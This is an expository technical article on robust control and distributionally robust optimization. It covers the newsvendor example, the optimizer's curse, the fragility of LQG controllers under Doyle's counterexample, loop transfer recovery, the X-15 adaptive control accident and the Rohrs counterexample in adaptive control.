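# Robust control and distributionally robust optimization as remedies for nominal optimization

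## Optimizing against a single model, and how it goes wrong

Robust control and distributionally robust optimization are methods for choosing a design or decision when the model behind it may be wrong. Robust control comes from engineering, where the choice is usually a feedback controller for something like an aircraft or a chemical plant. Distributionally robust optimization comes from operations research and statistics, where the choice may be an inventory level, an investment portfolio or a schedule for power stations. In both, the designer specifies a range of ways the world may differ from the model and looks for a decision that performs acceptably across that range.

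Robust control and distributionally robust optimization are responses to nominal optimization, which means choosing the decision that performs best under a single model. This nominal model is the one set of parameter values, or the one probability distribution, that the designer treats as true. Examples include tuning an autopilot to one estimate of an aircraft's mass and scheduling generators against one forecast of demand. The real system will differ from the model and will also meet disturbances, which are outside influences such as a gust, a surge in demand or a failed component. Model errors and disturbances matter more the harder the designer has pushed the decision towards the optimum, because optimizing tends to remove slack that looks wasteful under the nominal model but would often have absorbed them.

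### A newspaper seller's order

The newsvendor problem is the standard small example. Each day a seller must buy newspapers before knowing demand, and unsold papers are worthless. Suppose each paper costs 4 and sells for 10. The seller believes that daily demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and this distribution is the nominal model.

The best order depends on what the seller expects to gain or lose from one more paper. If the extra paper sells, the seller gains 6, which is called the underage cost because it is the profit lost by ordering one too few. If it does not sell, the seller loses 4, the overage cost. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say to keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one falls below the overage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. Here that threshold is 4/10, so the seller should stop where demand has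 a 60% chance of being at or below the order. For a normal distribution that point is 0.253 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.253 × 30, or about 107.6 papers. The average profit is then about 484 a day.

An average can hide the rare, large losses in the tail of a loss distribution. The usual summary of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define it in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* alongside the older value at risk, the loss that the decision-maker will not exceed with a given probability, commonly 90%, 95% or 99%. With an order of 107.6, the seller earns at least 76 on 95% of days, and value at risk measures only this threshold. CVaR covers the remaining 5% of days, on which the seller loses 49 on average.

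Value at risk can rate two portfolios held together as riskier than the sum of their separate risks, and it is hard to minimize. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is much easier to minimize. They add to a threshold α the average amount by which losses exceed α, divided by the tail fraction (0.05, say), and minimize the total over α. The minimum is the CVaR, and the α that attains it is the value at risk. When the loss is convex in the decision, a computer can minimize over the decision and α together. With sampled scenarios and linear losses, the problem becomes a linear program.

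### Four versions of the same problem

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), distinguishes four ways the seller could have set up the problem. Write x for the decision, z for the uncertain quantity and ℓ(x, z) for the loss. A deterministic problem replaces z with a point estimate. A stochastic program averages the loss over one distribution P. A robust problem drops probabilities and uses an uncertainty set U, the set of parameter values or disturbances against which the design must hold. A distributionally robust problem uses an ambiguity set 𝒫, the set of probability distributions against which the decision must hold, and minimizes the average loss under the worst of them. Herbert Scarf solved a newsvendor problem of this last kind in 1958, for a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

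The table applies all four to the newspaper seller. The robust version assumes that demand lies between 70 and 130. The distributionally robust version keeps the normal shape and the standard deviation of 30, but lets the mean lie between 85 and 115. The last two columns give daily profit if the nominal model is correct.

| Problem | Formula | Order | Average profit | Average over the worst 5% of days |
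|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | min over x of ℓ(x, ẑ), with ẑ = 100 | 100 | 480 | −19 |
| Stochastic | min over x of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] | 107.6 | 484 | −49 |
| Robust | min over x of max over z in U of ℓ(x, z) | 70 | 395 | 101 |
| Distributionally robust | min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] | 92.6 | 469 | 11 |

The deterministic and stochastic versions are both nominal optimization, since each trusts one model. The deterministic order happens to do nearly as well as the stochastic one here, but the calculation behind it predicts a profit of 600, while the true average is 480. The prediction is too high because unusually high demand cannot make up for unusually low demand once the papers have run out. Kuhn and colleagues refer to this mistake by its established name, the "flaw of averages".

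The robust order earns at least 420 for any demand in the set, while the stochastic order of 107.6 could earn as little as 270. If the nominal model is right, this protection costs the seller an average of 89 a day. It also doesn't extend to demand outside the set, and under the nominal distribution demand falls below 70, the bottom of the set, on about 16% of days. The distributionally robust order costs only 15 a day but protects the seller less. If mean demand is really 85, it earns an average of 394, compared with 380 for the stochastic order.

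Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) explain in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the distributionally robust form contains two of the others as extremes. If the ambiguity set holds a single distribution, the problem is a stochastic program. If it holds every distribution on U, the worst of them puts all its probability on the worst point of U, so the problem becomes robust optimization. Between these extremes, the problem depends on which distributions the designer includes in the set.

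### The optimizer's curse

So far the seller's model has been either right or wrong by a fixed amount. In practice the numbers come from data and carry random errors, and optimization tends to favor options whose values are overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased, meaning right on average.

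In the simplest case, two options are both worth zero, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is +1 three times out of four, and the decision-maker picks an option with that estimate. The rest of the time, both estimates are −1. The estimate for the chosen option therefore averages +0.5, although its true value is zero. If the two errors are always equal, the average is zero, because neither option ever looks better than the other.

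Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives the general proof, which takes three steps.

1. Call the chosen option A and the truly best option B. A has the higher estimate (or ties), since otherwise the decision-maker would have chosen B.
2. B has the higher true value (or ties), by definition. So the overestimate of A, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the overestimate of B.
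3. The overestimate of B averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and noise plays no part in which option is B. The overestimate of A therefore averages zero or more.

The effect grows with the number of options. When all options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Suppose the newspaper seller compares ten products, each truly worth 484 a day, using estimates with a standard error of 50. The highest estimate will be about 561 on average.

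Disappointment is smaller when the options really differ in value, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to* the paper (2007) fixes a simulation error and gives new figures for three options whose true values lie one standard error apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but is still disappointed by an average of 0.54 standard errors, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

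The curse first damages the forecast. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice, and the decision-maker's only mistake is to expect too much of it. The choice itself suffers when some estimates are noisier than others, because a very noisy estimate is more likely to be the highest. Large optimization problems are vulnerable to this because an optimizer searching over thousands of possible decisions tends to pick one that the model overestimates. Finance researchers call this error maximization, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

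Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts from a prior, a distribution describing how values of this kind usually turn out, and pulls each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. If products like the seller's earn 484 on average with a spread of 50, an estimate of 560 with a standard error of 50 should shrink to 522. If the prior is correct, the expected disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no good source for the prior, and proposes a set-based rule instead. The decision-maker sets the lowest acceptable value, then chooses the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most before the value drops below it. This rule is already a form of robust design, and it also requires a judgement about the relative sizes of the possible errors.

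The curse is common in published work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them the researchers measured the improvement with a model of the same kind, and in 35 with the same fitted model. Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published gains for refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would have produced similar estimates even if those published gains were false, but it does not show that they are false. Fitting one model for the decision and a separate one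 for the evaluation did not fix the problem, because both models can share the same systematic error.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Shrinking an estimate towards a prior assumes that the decision-maker can state one. Since the work of Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in 1921, economists have separated risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the best-known illustrations. In one, the first of two urns holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the second holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on.

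*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes a version with a single urn that makes the conflict with ordinary probability exact. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone with a single set of probabilities cannot hold both preferences strictly, because the first implies that red is likelier than black, and the second, once yellow cancels from both sides, implies that black is likelier than red.

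Worst-case reasoning over a set of distributions produces exactly this pattern. The chance of drawing red is one third whatever the urn holds, while the chance of drawing black could be zero. Similarly, "black or yellow" always has a two-thirds chance of winning, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be as low as one third. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this reasoning in 1989 with a theory in which the decision-maker ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. This is the distributionally robust problem, stated in terms of utilities instead of losses.

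People still disagree about whether a rational person should choose this way. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone who accepts a short list of plausible axioms must act as if they held a single probability distribution, and the urn preferences violate one of those axioms. Formenti defends the preferences, at least when the stakes are high. Ellsberg himself described behavior milder than full worst-case choice, in which people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

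### Three ways to lose, and what helps against each

The newspaper seller can lose money for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A seller can lose money through bad luck even when the model is correct. If demand follows the seller's model, about one day in 44 brings 40 customers or fewer, and at 40 an order of 107.6 loses 30. More data would not help, but a different objective would, such as minimizing CVaR, which leads to a smaller order. The seller could also keep a cash reserve to cover the bad days. Minimizing CVaR is closely related to distributional robustness. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a class of risk measures, including CVaR, can be rewritten as a worst-case average over a set of distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than twenty times as likely as the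 nominal model does. A seller who minimizes CVaR is therefore also protected against some errors in the probabilities.

Another reason is that the model's parameters or probabilities are wrong. For example, demand is normal, as assumed, but its mean is 85 rather than the assumed value. Robust and distributionally robust optimization are best suited to this kind of error, and they work to the extent that the uncertainty set contains the true parameters or distribution. Better data and Bayesian shrinkage address the same error by bringing the nominal model closer to the truth.

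The hardest losses come from events that the model cannot represent. If the delivery van breaks down or the city closes the street, no value of the mean or standard deviation in the seller's model accounts for it. The counterpart in control engineering is unmodelled dynamics, which is behaviour of the real system that the design model leaves out, such as the bending of a wing treated as rigid in the design. Tuning a system closely to a list of known disturbances can even make it more fragile to disturbances not on the list, a pattern that physicists later named highly optimized tolerance.

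Decision theorists use "misspecification" for the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a criterion for it. The decision-maker lists the models that have some scientific or practical basis, then considers every other distribution too, with a penalty that rises with its distance from the nearest listed model. A decision's score is the lowest value, across all these distributions, of its expected utility plus the penalty. As the penalty gets heavier, the score approaches the lowest expected utility over the listed models alone. A lighter penalty reflects greater concern that the list is wrong.

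This widens the protection but does not make it complete. Relative entropy, the most common measure of distance here, gives an infinite penalty to any distribution that puts weight on an event to which every listed model assigns probability zero, so events the designer has ruled out stay ruled out. Other ways of defining the set can include new values of demand, but none can account for a van breakdown if the loss function does not include the van. To guard against that kind of event, the seller needs a better model or protection that does not depend on the model, such as a second supplier. Simply enlarging the set does not solve the problem. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if a decision-maker allows for too many ways of being wrong, the analysis may have little of value left to offer.

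## Optimal control without guaranteed margins, 1960–1978

A newspaper seller who trusts the wrong model loses some profit each day, but a controller designed around the wrong model can make the system unstable through its own corrections. In the 1970s, control engineers found that their standard method of optimal design gave no general protection against this instability, even though one half of the method came with a strong guarantee.

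### Feedback and stability margins

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and acts to correct it, as a person does when adjusting a shower. If the water is cold, they turn the tap towards hot, but the hot water takes a few seconds to arrive. If they turn the tap too far, or keep turning it before the hot water arrives, the temperature swings between too hot and too cold.

A feedback loop's gain is the size of its correction for a given error. Its phase lag is how late the correction comes, which engineers measure in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. The loop becomes unstable when an oscillation travels around it and returns at full strength, late enough to reinforce itself rather than cancel.

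Stability margins measure how far a feedback loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise or fall before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate. If the critical oscillation has a period of one second, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows an extra delay of a sixth of a second, while 9 degrees allows only a fortieth of a second.

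Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote a US military specification that required such margins in aircraft. The margins were meant to allow for errors in the model, changes caused by weather, ageing or manufacturing, and mistakes in maintenance. The specification called for varying one loop at a time, which Lehtomaki and colleagues considered inadequate because all of an aircraft's control surfaces become more or less effective together when it changes speed or height.

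### The regulator and its guarantee

Optimal control, which Rudolf Kalman did much to found around 1960, starts from a cost instead of a margin. The designer writes a linear model, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where the state x lists the quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as position and speed, and u is the control signal. The cost is the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q penalizes deviations and R penalizes control effort. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the rule u = −Kx that minimizes this cost. The designer finds the matrix K by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

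Nothing in the cost mentions model error, yet the LQR tolerates a good deal of it. For a system with one control signal, let g(jω) be the complex number that gives the size and phase of an oscillation of frequency ω after one trip round the loop. An oscillation sustains itself if g equals −1. Kalman showed that an LQR always satisfies |1 + g(jω)| ≥ 1, so g never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. The margins follow from geometry:

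1. If the true gain is m times the modelled one, the loop reaches the edge of instability only where g = −1/m. For every m above ½ that point lies inside the circle, so g cannot be there. The gain can therefore rise without limit or fall by up to 50%.
2. A change of phase alone can turn g into −1 only where g has size 1. All such points outside the circle are at least 60 degrees away from −1, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

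In *Editorial*, a short history of the period, Safonov and Fan (1997) credit two pieces of work at MIT with the extension to several control channels. P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the gain limits hold even when all the channels change at once, and Safonov and Athans proved the same for phase the next year. The result requires R to be diagonal, so that the cost has no cross-terms between channels. Without that condition, Lehtomaki and colleagues could construct regulators with arbitrarily small gain margins.

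The unlimited gain increase also holds only in the model. Lehtomaki (1981) points out in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis* that the phase of a physical system is completely uncertain at high enough frequencies, so a large enough gain will always destabilize it.

Designers still use the LQR's guaranteed margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) applies them to wing rock, a rolling oscillation that aircraft can develop at steep angles to the airflow. A competing nonlinear controller had equally large margins in the example, but only the LQR's margins at the control inputs are guaranteed at every flight condition.

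### Adding the Kalman filter

The LQR needs an exact measurement of every state, and few systems have the sensors for that. The usual substitute is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from a few noisy measurements y = Cx + v. The filter runs a copy of the model, compares the measurement it predicts with the real one, and corrects its estimate x̂ in proportion to the difference:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

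The matrix L minimizes the estimate's average squared error, given the assumed strengths of the measurement noise and the noise disturbing the system. Feeding the estimate to the regulator, so that u = −Kx̂, gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. The designer can compute K and L separately, and the resulting controller is still optimal for the model.

The filter alone has margins that mirror those of the LQR, so engineers had some reason to hope the combination would be robust too, but early applications disappointed them. Safonov and Fan recount a design study for the Trident submarine in which an LQG controller made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design.

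### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle, then working with Honeywell, showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins at all. His example has two states, one control signal and one measurement:

- ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v

The system is unstable without control. The same noise w, of intensity σ, disturbs both states, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q sets the weight on deviations relative to control effort. Both halves of the design have closed-form solutions. The regulator multiplies each estimated state by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects each estimate by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the measurement error.

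Now suppose that the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, while the filter's equations still have m = 1. The complete loop has four states, two real and two estimated, and its stability depends on a polynomial of degree four. The factor m appears in only two of the coefficients:

- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df
- 1 + (1 − m)df

The loop can be stable only if both are positive. The first is positive when m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df), and the second when m < 1 + 1/(df). As q and σ grow, so do d and f, and both limits on m approach 1.

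With q = σ = 1, d and f are both about 4.24. A full stability calculation gives a stable range for m of 0.92 to 1.06, so an actuator 6% stronger than expected destabilizes the loop. So does a phase lag of more than 9 degrees or a phase lead of 3.4 degrees. If the controller could measure both states exactly, the LQR for the same plant and the same q would have a phase margin of about 62 degrees and would tolerate any m above 2/f, or 0.47.

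Raising both weights to 1,000 makes the LQR more tolerant, with stability for any m above 0.06, but narrows the LQG loop's stable range to between about 0.973 and 1.0009. This was a problem for practitioners, who often raised these weights in the hope of making a design less sensitive. Lowering q and σ toward zero reduces df only to 16, and a gain error of 6.25% still makes the LQG loop unstable.

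Minimizing the LQG cost in this example leads to a fragile controller even when the controller is found without the LQG formulas. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) took a sampled-time version of the example with weights of 1,000, for which the LQG controller's phase margin is 0.07 degrees. They then searched for a controller by trial and improvement, starting from random settings. The best one had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and a phase margin of 0.33 degrees. Randomly perturbing the control signal during training recovered some robustness but worsened performance.

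### Noise is not model error

LQG design accounts for uncertainty only as noise added from outside, whose strength does not depend on what the controller does. In a stable linear loop, more noise makes the state fluctuate more, but no amount of it can make the loop unstable. An error in the actuator gain can, because its effect is proportional to the control signal. The error corrupts the filter's prediction, and the corrupted estimate changes the control signal, which feeds back into the prediction. In Doyle's example, the average value of the quadratic objective is the lowest possible when the gain m is 1 and infinite when m is 1.06.

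Lehtomaki shows that the LQR's margins return if the model inside the filter changes along with the real plant. This result has little practical use, because a designer who could keep the model matched to the plant would have no model error.

The counterexample shows that no margin holds for every LQG controller, but it doesn't determine how much error a particular controller can tolerate. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives a tolerance for each system. If the model error is below that tolerance, the controller stabilizes the real plant, and its extra cost grows no faster than the square of the error. Lehtomaki notes that some LQG controllers have better margins than the corresponding LQR. But he also reproduces a published design with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and warns that the time responses of controllers with inadequate margins can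 look quite reasonable. LQG designers therefore have to check the margins of each design, as engineers using older methods always had.

Fragility also increases the amount of data needed to learn a controller. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the excess cost of any method that learns a linear controller from a fixed dataset. The bound is high when the cost depends strongly on parameters that are hard to estimate from the data. Variants of Doyle's system can have such parameters. A better learning algorithm cannot overcome the bound, but a better experiment or a redesigned plant might lower it.

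### Loop transfer recovery

The first systematic repair was loop transfer recovery, which Doyle and Stein (1979) introduced in *Robustness with observers*. The designer begins with an LQR that has good margins, then designs the filter as if extra noise of intensity ρ entered the system together with the control signal. This fictitious noise makes the filter rely less on the model's prediction of the control signal's effect and more on the measurements. As ρ grows, the loop behaves more like the LQR loop.

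The table applies this to Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1. The average cost assumes that the nominal model is correct and is given as a multiple of the LQG optimum.

| Fictitious noise ρ | Stable range of m | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.45 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 600 |

The cost rises because a filter that relies heavily on its measurements also passes on their noise. At ρ = 1,000,000 it corrects the second state by 1,046 times the measurement error, compared with 4.2 times in the original design, and the regulator sends the resulting jitter to the actuator. An unstable plant with a single noisy sensor is a harsh test, and the cost rises less where measurements are good. A moderate ρ already gives a useful margin here, while the last steps towards the LQR's margins raise the cost by far the most.

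Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications*, explain that this is why engineers usually settle for partial recovery. Full recovery also requires a minimum-phase plant, which excludes, for example, systems that first respond in the wrong direction. The recovered margins may apply only where the control signal enters the plant. A mirror-image procedure by Huibert Kwakernaak recovers the filter's margins at the plant's output, but Lehtomaki warns that neither procedure necessarily provides margins at both the input and the output.

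Loop transfer recovery was among the most common robust design methods by 1987, according to a survey that Mahinzaeim and Mehran quote. Research then moved towards H-infinity control, which includes a limit on worst-case amplification in the design problem.

LQG and H-infinity methods can also work together. Each LIGO detector has more than 300 feedback controllers, mostly tuned by hand, and the noise they inject hides faint low-frequency signals. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) used LQG design to find the lowest control noise achievable on one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned. The optimal controllers were so close to instability that small changes in the instrument could make them unstable. Adding an H-infinity limit gave acceptable margins, and the resulting controllers closely resembled those LIGO's engineers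 had designed by hand.

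## Adaptive control and its failures under unmodelled dynamics, 1950s–1980s

Adaptive control is an alternative to a fixed design with stability margins. The controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, to correct for the designer's errors about the plant, the system under control. Engineers took it up in the 1950s for aircraft, whose response to the controls changes greatly with speed and altitude. It handles wrong parameter values well. But by the early 1980s researchers had shown that fast dynamics missing from the model, together with ordinary disturbances, could cause an adaptive controller to adjust its gains until the system became unstable.

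### The X-15 and its self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and as high as 108 km. Its tail surfaces worked well in dense air but had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a climb. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third carried Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive control system, which first flew in December 1961.

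NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into a desired rotation rate, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the MH-96 was designed to operate with almost no gain margin, raising the gain until the loop began to oscillate and then holding the oscillation at a small preset size.

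Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain how the system could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some energy at the frequency the system monitored, and they drove the gain down even when the loop was not close to instability. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so that the gain rose past the stability limit. On two flights before the accident, saturation in pitch had left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both.

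On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to about 80 km. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc in the thin air, and the interference repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gains. This mattered mainly at high altitude, where there was no air to push against and small rockets steered the aircraft. These rockets switched on when the gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%. They were off for most of the unpowered part of the flight through thin air, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this to Adams.

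Adams eventually switched to manual control of the rockets, but he apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and he turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. At about 73 km it entered a spin. The large commands and rotation rates during the spin kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, and the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km, but the pitch gain stayed high as the air thickened, and the tail surfaces began swinging through 20 degrees at the fastest rate they could move. Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up at about 18 km, and he was killed.

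Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The causes went well beyond that system. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, blame managers who did not require environmental testing of the onboard experiment, and ground controllers who kept telling the pilot, Adams, that he was in good shape after clear signs of malfunction. But they also conclude that oscillation of the adaptive system, the MH-96, produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Adams could probably have prevented this by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

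Thompson and Welsh refused to clear adaptation of blame for the loss, since in theory the system should have worked whatever the practical complications, but they did not think adaptation was the only cause. They also questioned whether aircraft needed adaptive control. Pilots had rated the fixed-gain X-15s about as highly as the adaptive one in most phases of flight, and the adaptive one was clearly better only in thin air and during re-entry.

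In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more optimistic about modern designs. They simulated the accident with a controller that has a stability proof and allows for actuator limits, and the simulated aircraft completed the flight. Their simulated fault was an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, whereas NASA's accounts describe electrical noise that lowered the gains and switched off the rockets. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the new controller can handle a damaged actuator, but much weaker evidence that it would have saved Adams.

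NASA later chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and an adaptive part raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear (NASA, 2015). Jeb Orr, who worked on the accident review, warned that engineers relying only on simulation might have missed the X-15's oscillation. Describing function analysis, an older analytical technique, accounts for the oscillation.

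### Update laws with a stability proof

The MH-96 had no general proof of stability, and researchers in the following decade looked for update laws they could prove stable. Their work produced the modern form of model-reference adaptive control. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) traces its origin to the MIT rule, which moved each gain in the direction that would reduce the squared error. Later designs derived the update from Lyapunov theory, in which one proves stability by finding an energy-like quantity that never increases.

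A simple case has a command r, a control signal u and a plant with output y that obeys ẏ = −y + 2u. The designer knows the form of this equation but not the numbers in it.

1. The reference model sets the desired response, for example ẏₘ = −3yₘ + 3r, which follows a new command with a time constant of a third of a second.
2. The controller applies u = k₁r − k₂y, where k₁ and k₂ are adjustable gains.
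3. The error is e = y − yₘ.
4. The gains change according to k̇₁ = −γre and k̇₂ = γye, where γ sets the speed of adaptation.

If the output is too low while the command is positive, for instance, e is negative and k₁ rises. Gains of k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1 would match the reference model exactly, but the controller is not given these values. The proof uses the function V = e²/2 + [(k₁ − 1.5)² + (k₂ − 1)²]/γ. Differentiating V and substituting the update law cancels every term that involves the gain errors, leaving V̇ = −3e². V therefore never increases, so the error and the gains stay bounded. For any bounded command the error goes to zero, though the gains need not reach 1.5 and 1. The designer needs to know only the sign of the control's effect.

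The proof depends on the plant having the assumed form. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) points out that the published proofs all required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the control signal and the output. Knowing it let the designer keep the phase lag in the error equation at or below 90 degrees. Physical systems do not satisfy that condition, because extra lag always appears at high frequencies.

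### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. Their design model was the first-order plant above, which in transfer-function form, with s standing for differentiation, is 2/(s + 1). The real plant had two additional, well-damped fast modes:

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

The extra factor hardly affects slow signals. The loop in the design model is stable however large the feedback gain k₂ becomes, but in the real plant it becomes unstable when k₂ passes about 17, with an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues set γ to 1 and started from the safe gains k₁ = 1.14 and k₂ = 0.65.

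| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | slow drift, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

The first cause of instability is phase lag. At 16.1 radians per second, the output of the real plant lags the command by 180 degrees, so it falls when the command rises. The update law then raises k₁, as it would if the response were too weak. This moves the output further in the wrong direction, the error grows, and k₁ rises again. Rohrs and colleagues describe the general mechanism as an operator with infinite gain. The update multiplies two signals, integrates the product and multiplies again, so an oscillation present in both signals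 produces an output whose amplitude grows steadily with time. In the first simulation, the loop became unstable while both gains were still well within the range that would have been stable if they had been held fixed.

Slow drift is harder to avoid because it needs no particular frequency. With a command of zero and a constant disturbance d, the error equals the output, so k̇₂ = y² and k₂ can never fall. The feedback reduces the output to d/(1 + 2k₂) but never to zero, so k₂ rises more and more slowly without stopping. With d = 3, the gain reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. Until then, the error keeps shrinking and the output looks settled. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and halving d makes the drift take about four times as long.

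In a 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that a physical system under these algorithms would eventually become unstable. By 1985 they said that instability was likely if engineers used the algorithms exactly as published. They also reported that low-pass filters did not solve the problem, and advised using adaptive control only with a safeguard, such as a known stable controller to switch to.

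Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, published a commentary alongside the 1985 paper. He accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not explain the whole problem. He attributed the failure to the limited information in the controller's data. With a constant command, the data show only the plant's steady response, and here every pair of gains on the line k₁ − k₂ = ½ gives the right steady response. The data therefore do not determine the individual gains, and a disturbance can push them along this line until the loop becomes unstable. A command that oscillates slowly enough and strongly enough determines both gains and keeps them from drifting.

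### Repairs and what they guarantee

Researchers responded with several changes to the update law. The table shows three of them applied to the last simulation above, with a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3. The final values are based on the assumption that the gain changes slowly compared with the plant.

| Repair | Change to the update law | Final k₂ | Final output error |
|---|---|---|---|
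| None | k̇₂ = ye | passes 17 | – |
| Dead zone | no update while the error is below 0.2 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Projection | k₂ may not exceed 10 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Leakage | k̇₂ = ye − 0.01k₂ | 5.8 | 0.24 |

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. Its width depends on how large a disturbance the designer expects. If the disturbance were 10, the error would not fall below 0.2 until k₂ reached 24.5, well past the stability limit.

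Leakage steadily pulls each gain back towards zero, or towards a prior estimate, so that a small persistent error cannot accumulate for ever. Even without a disturbance, it also pulls the gains away from good values. If the plant is unstable without control, the gains can decay until the system starts to oscillate, which then provides the data to relearn them. Leakage of this strength also fails against a large enough disturbance. For example, a disturbance of 20 would drive k₂ to about 21.

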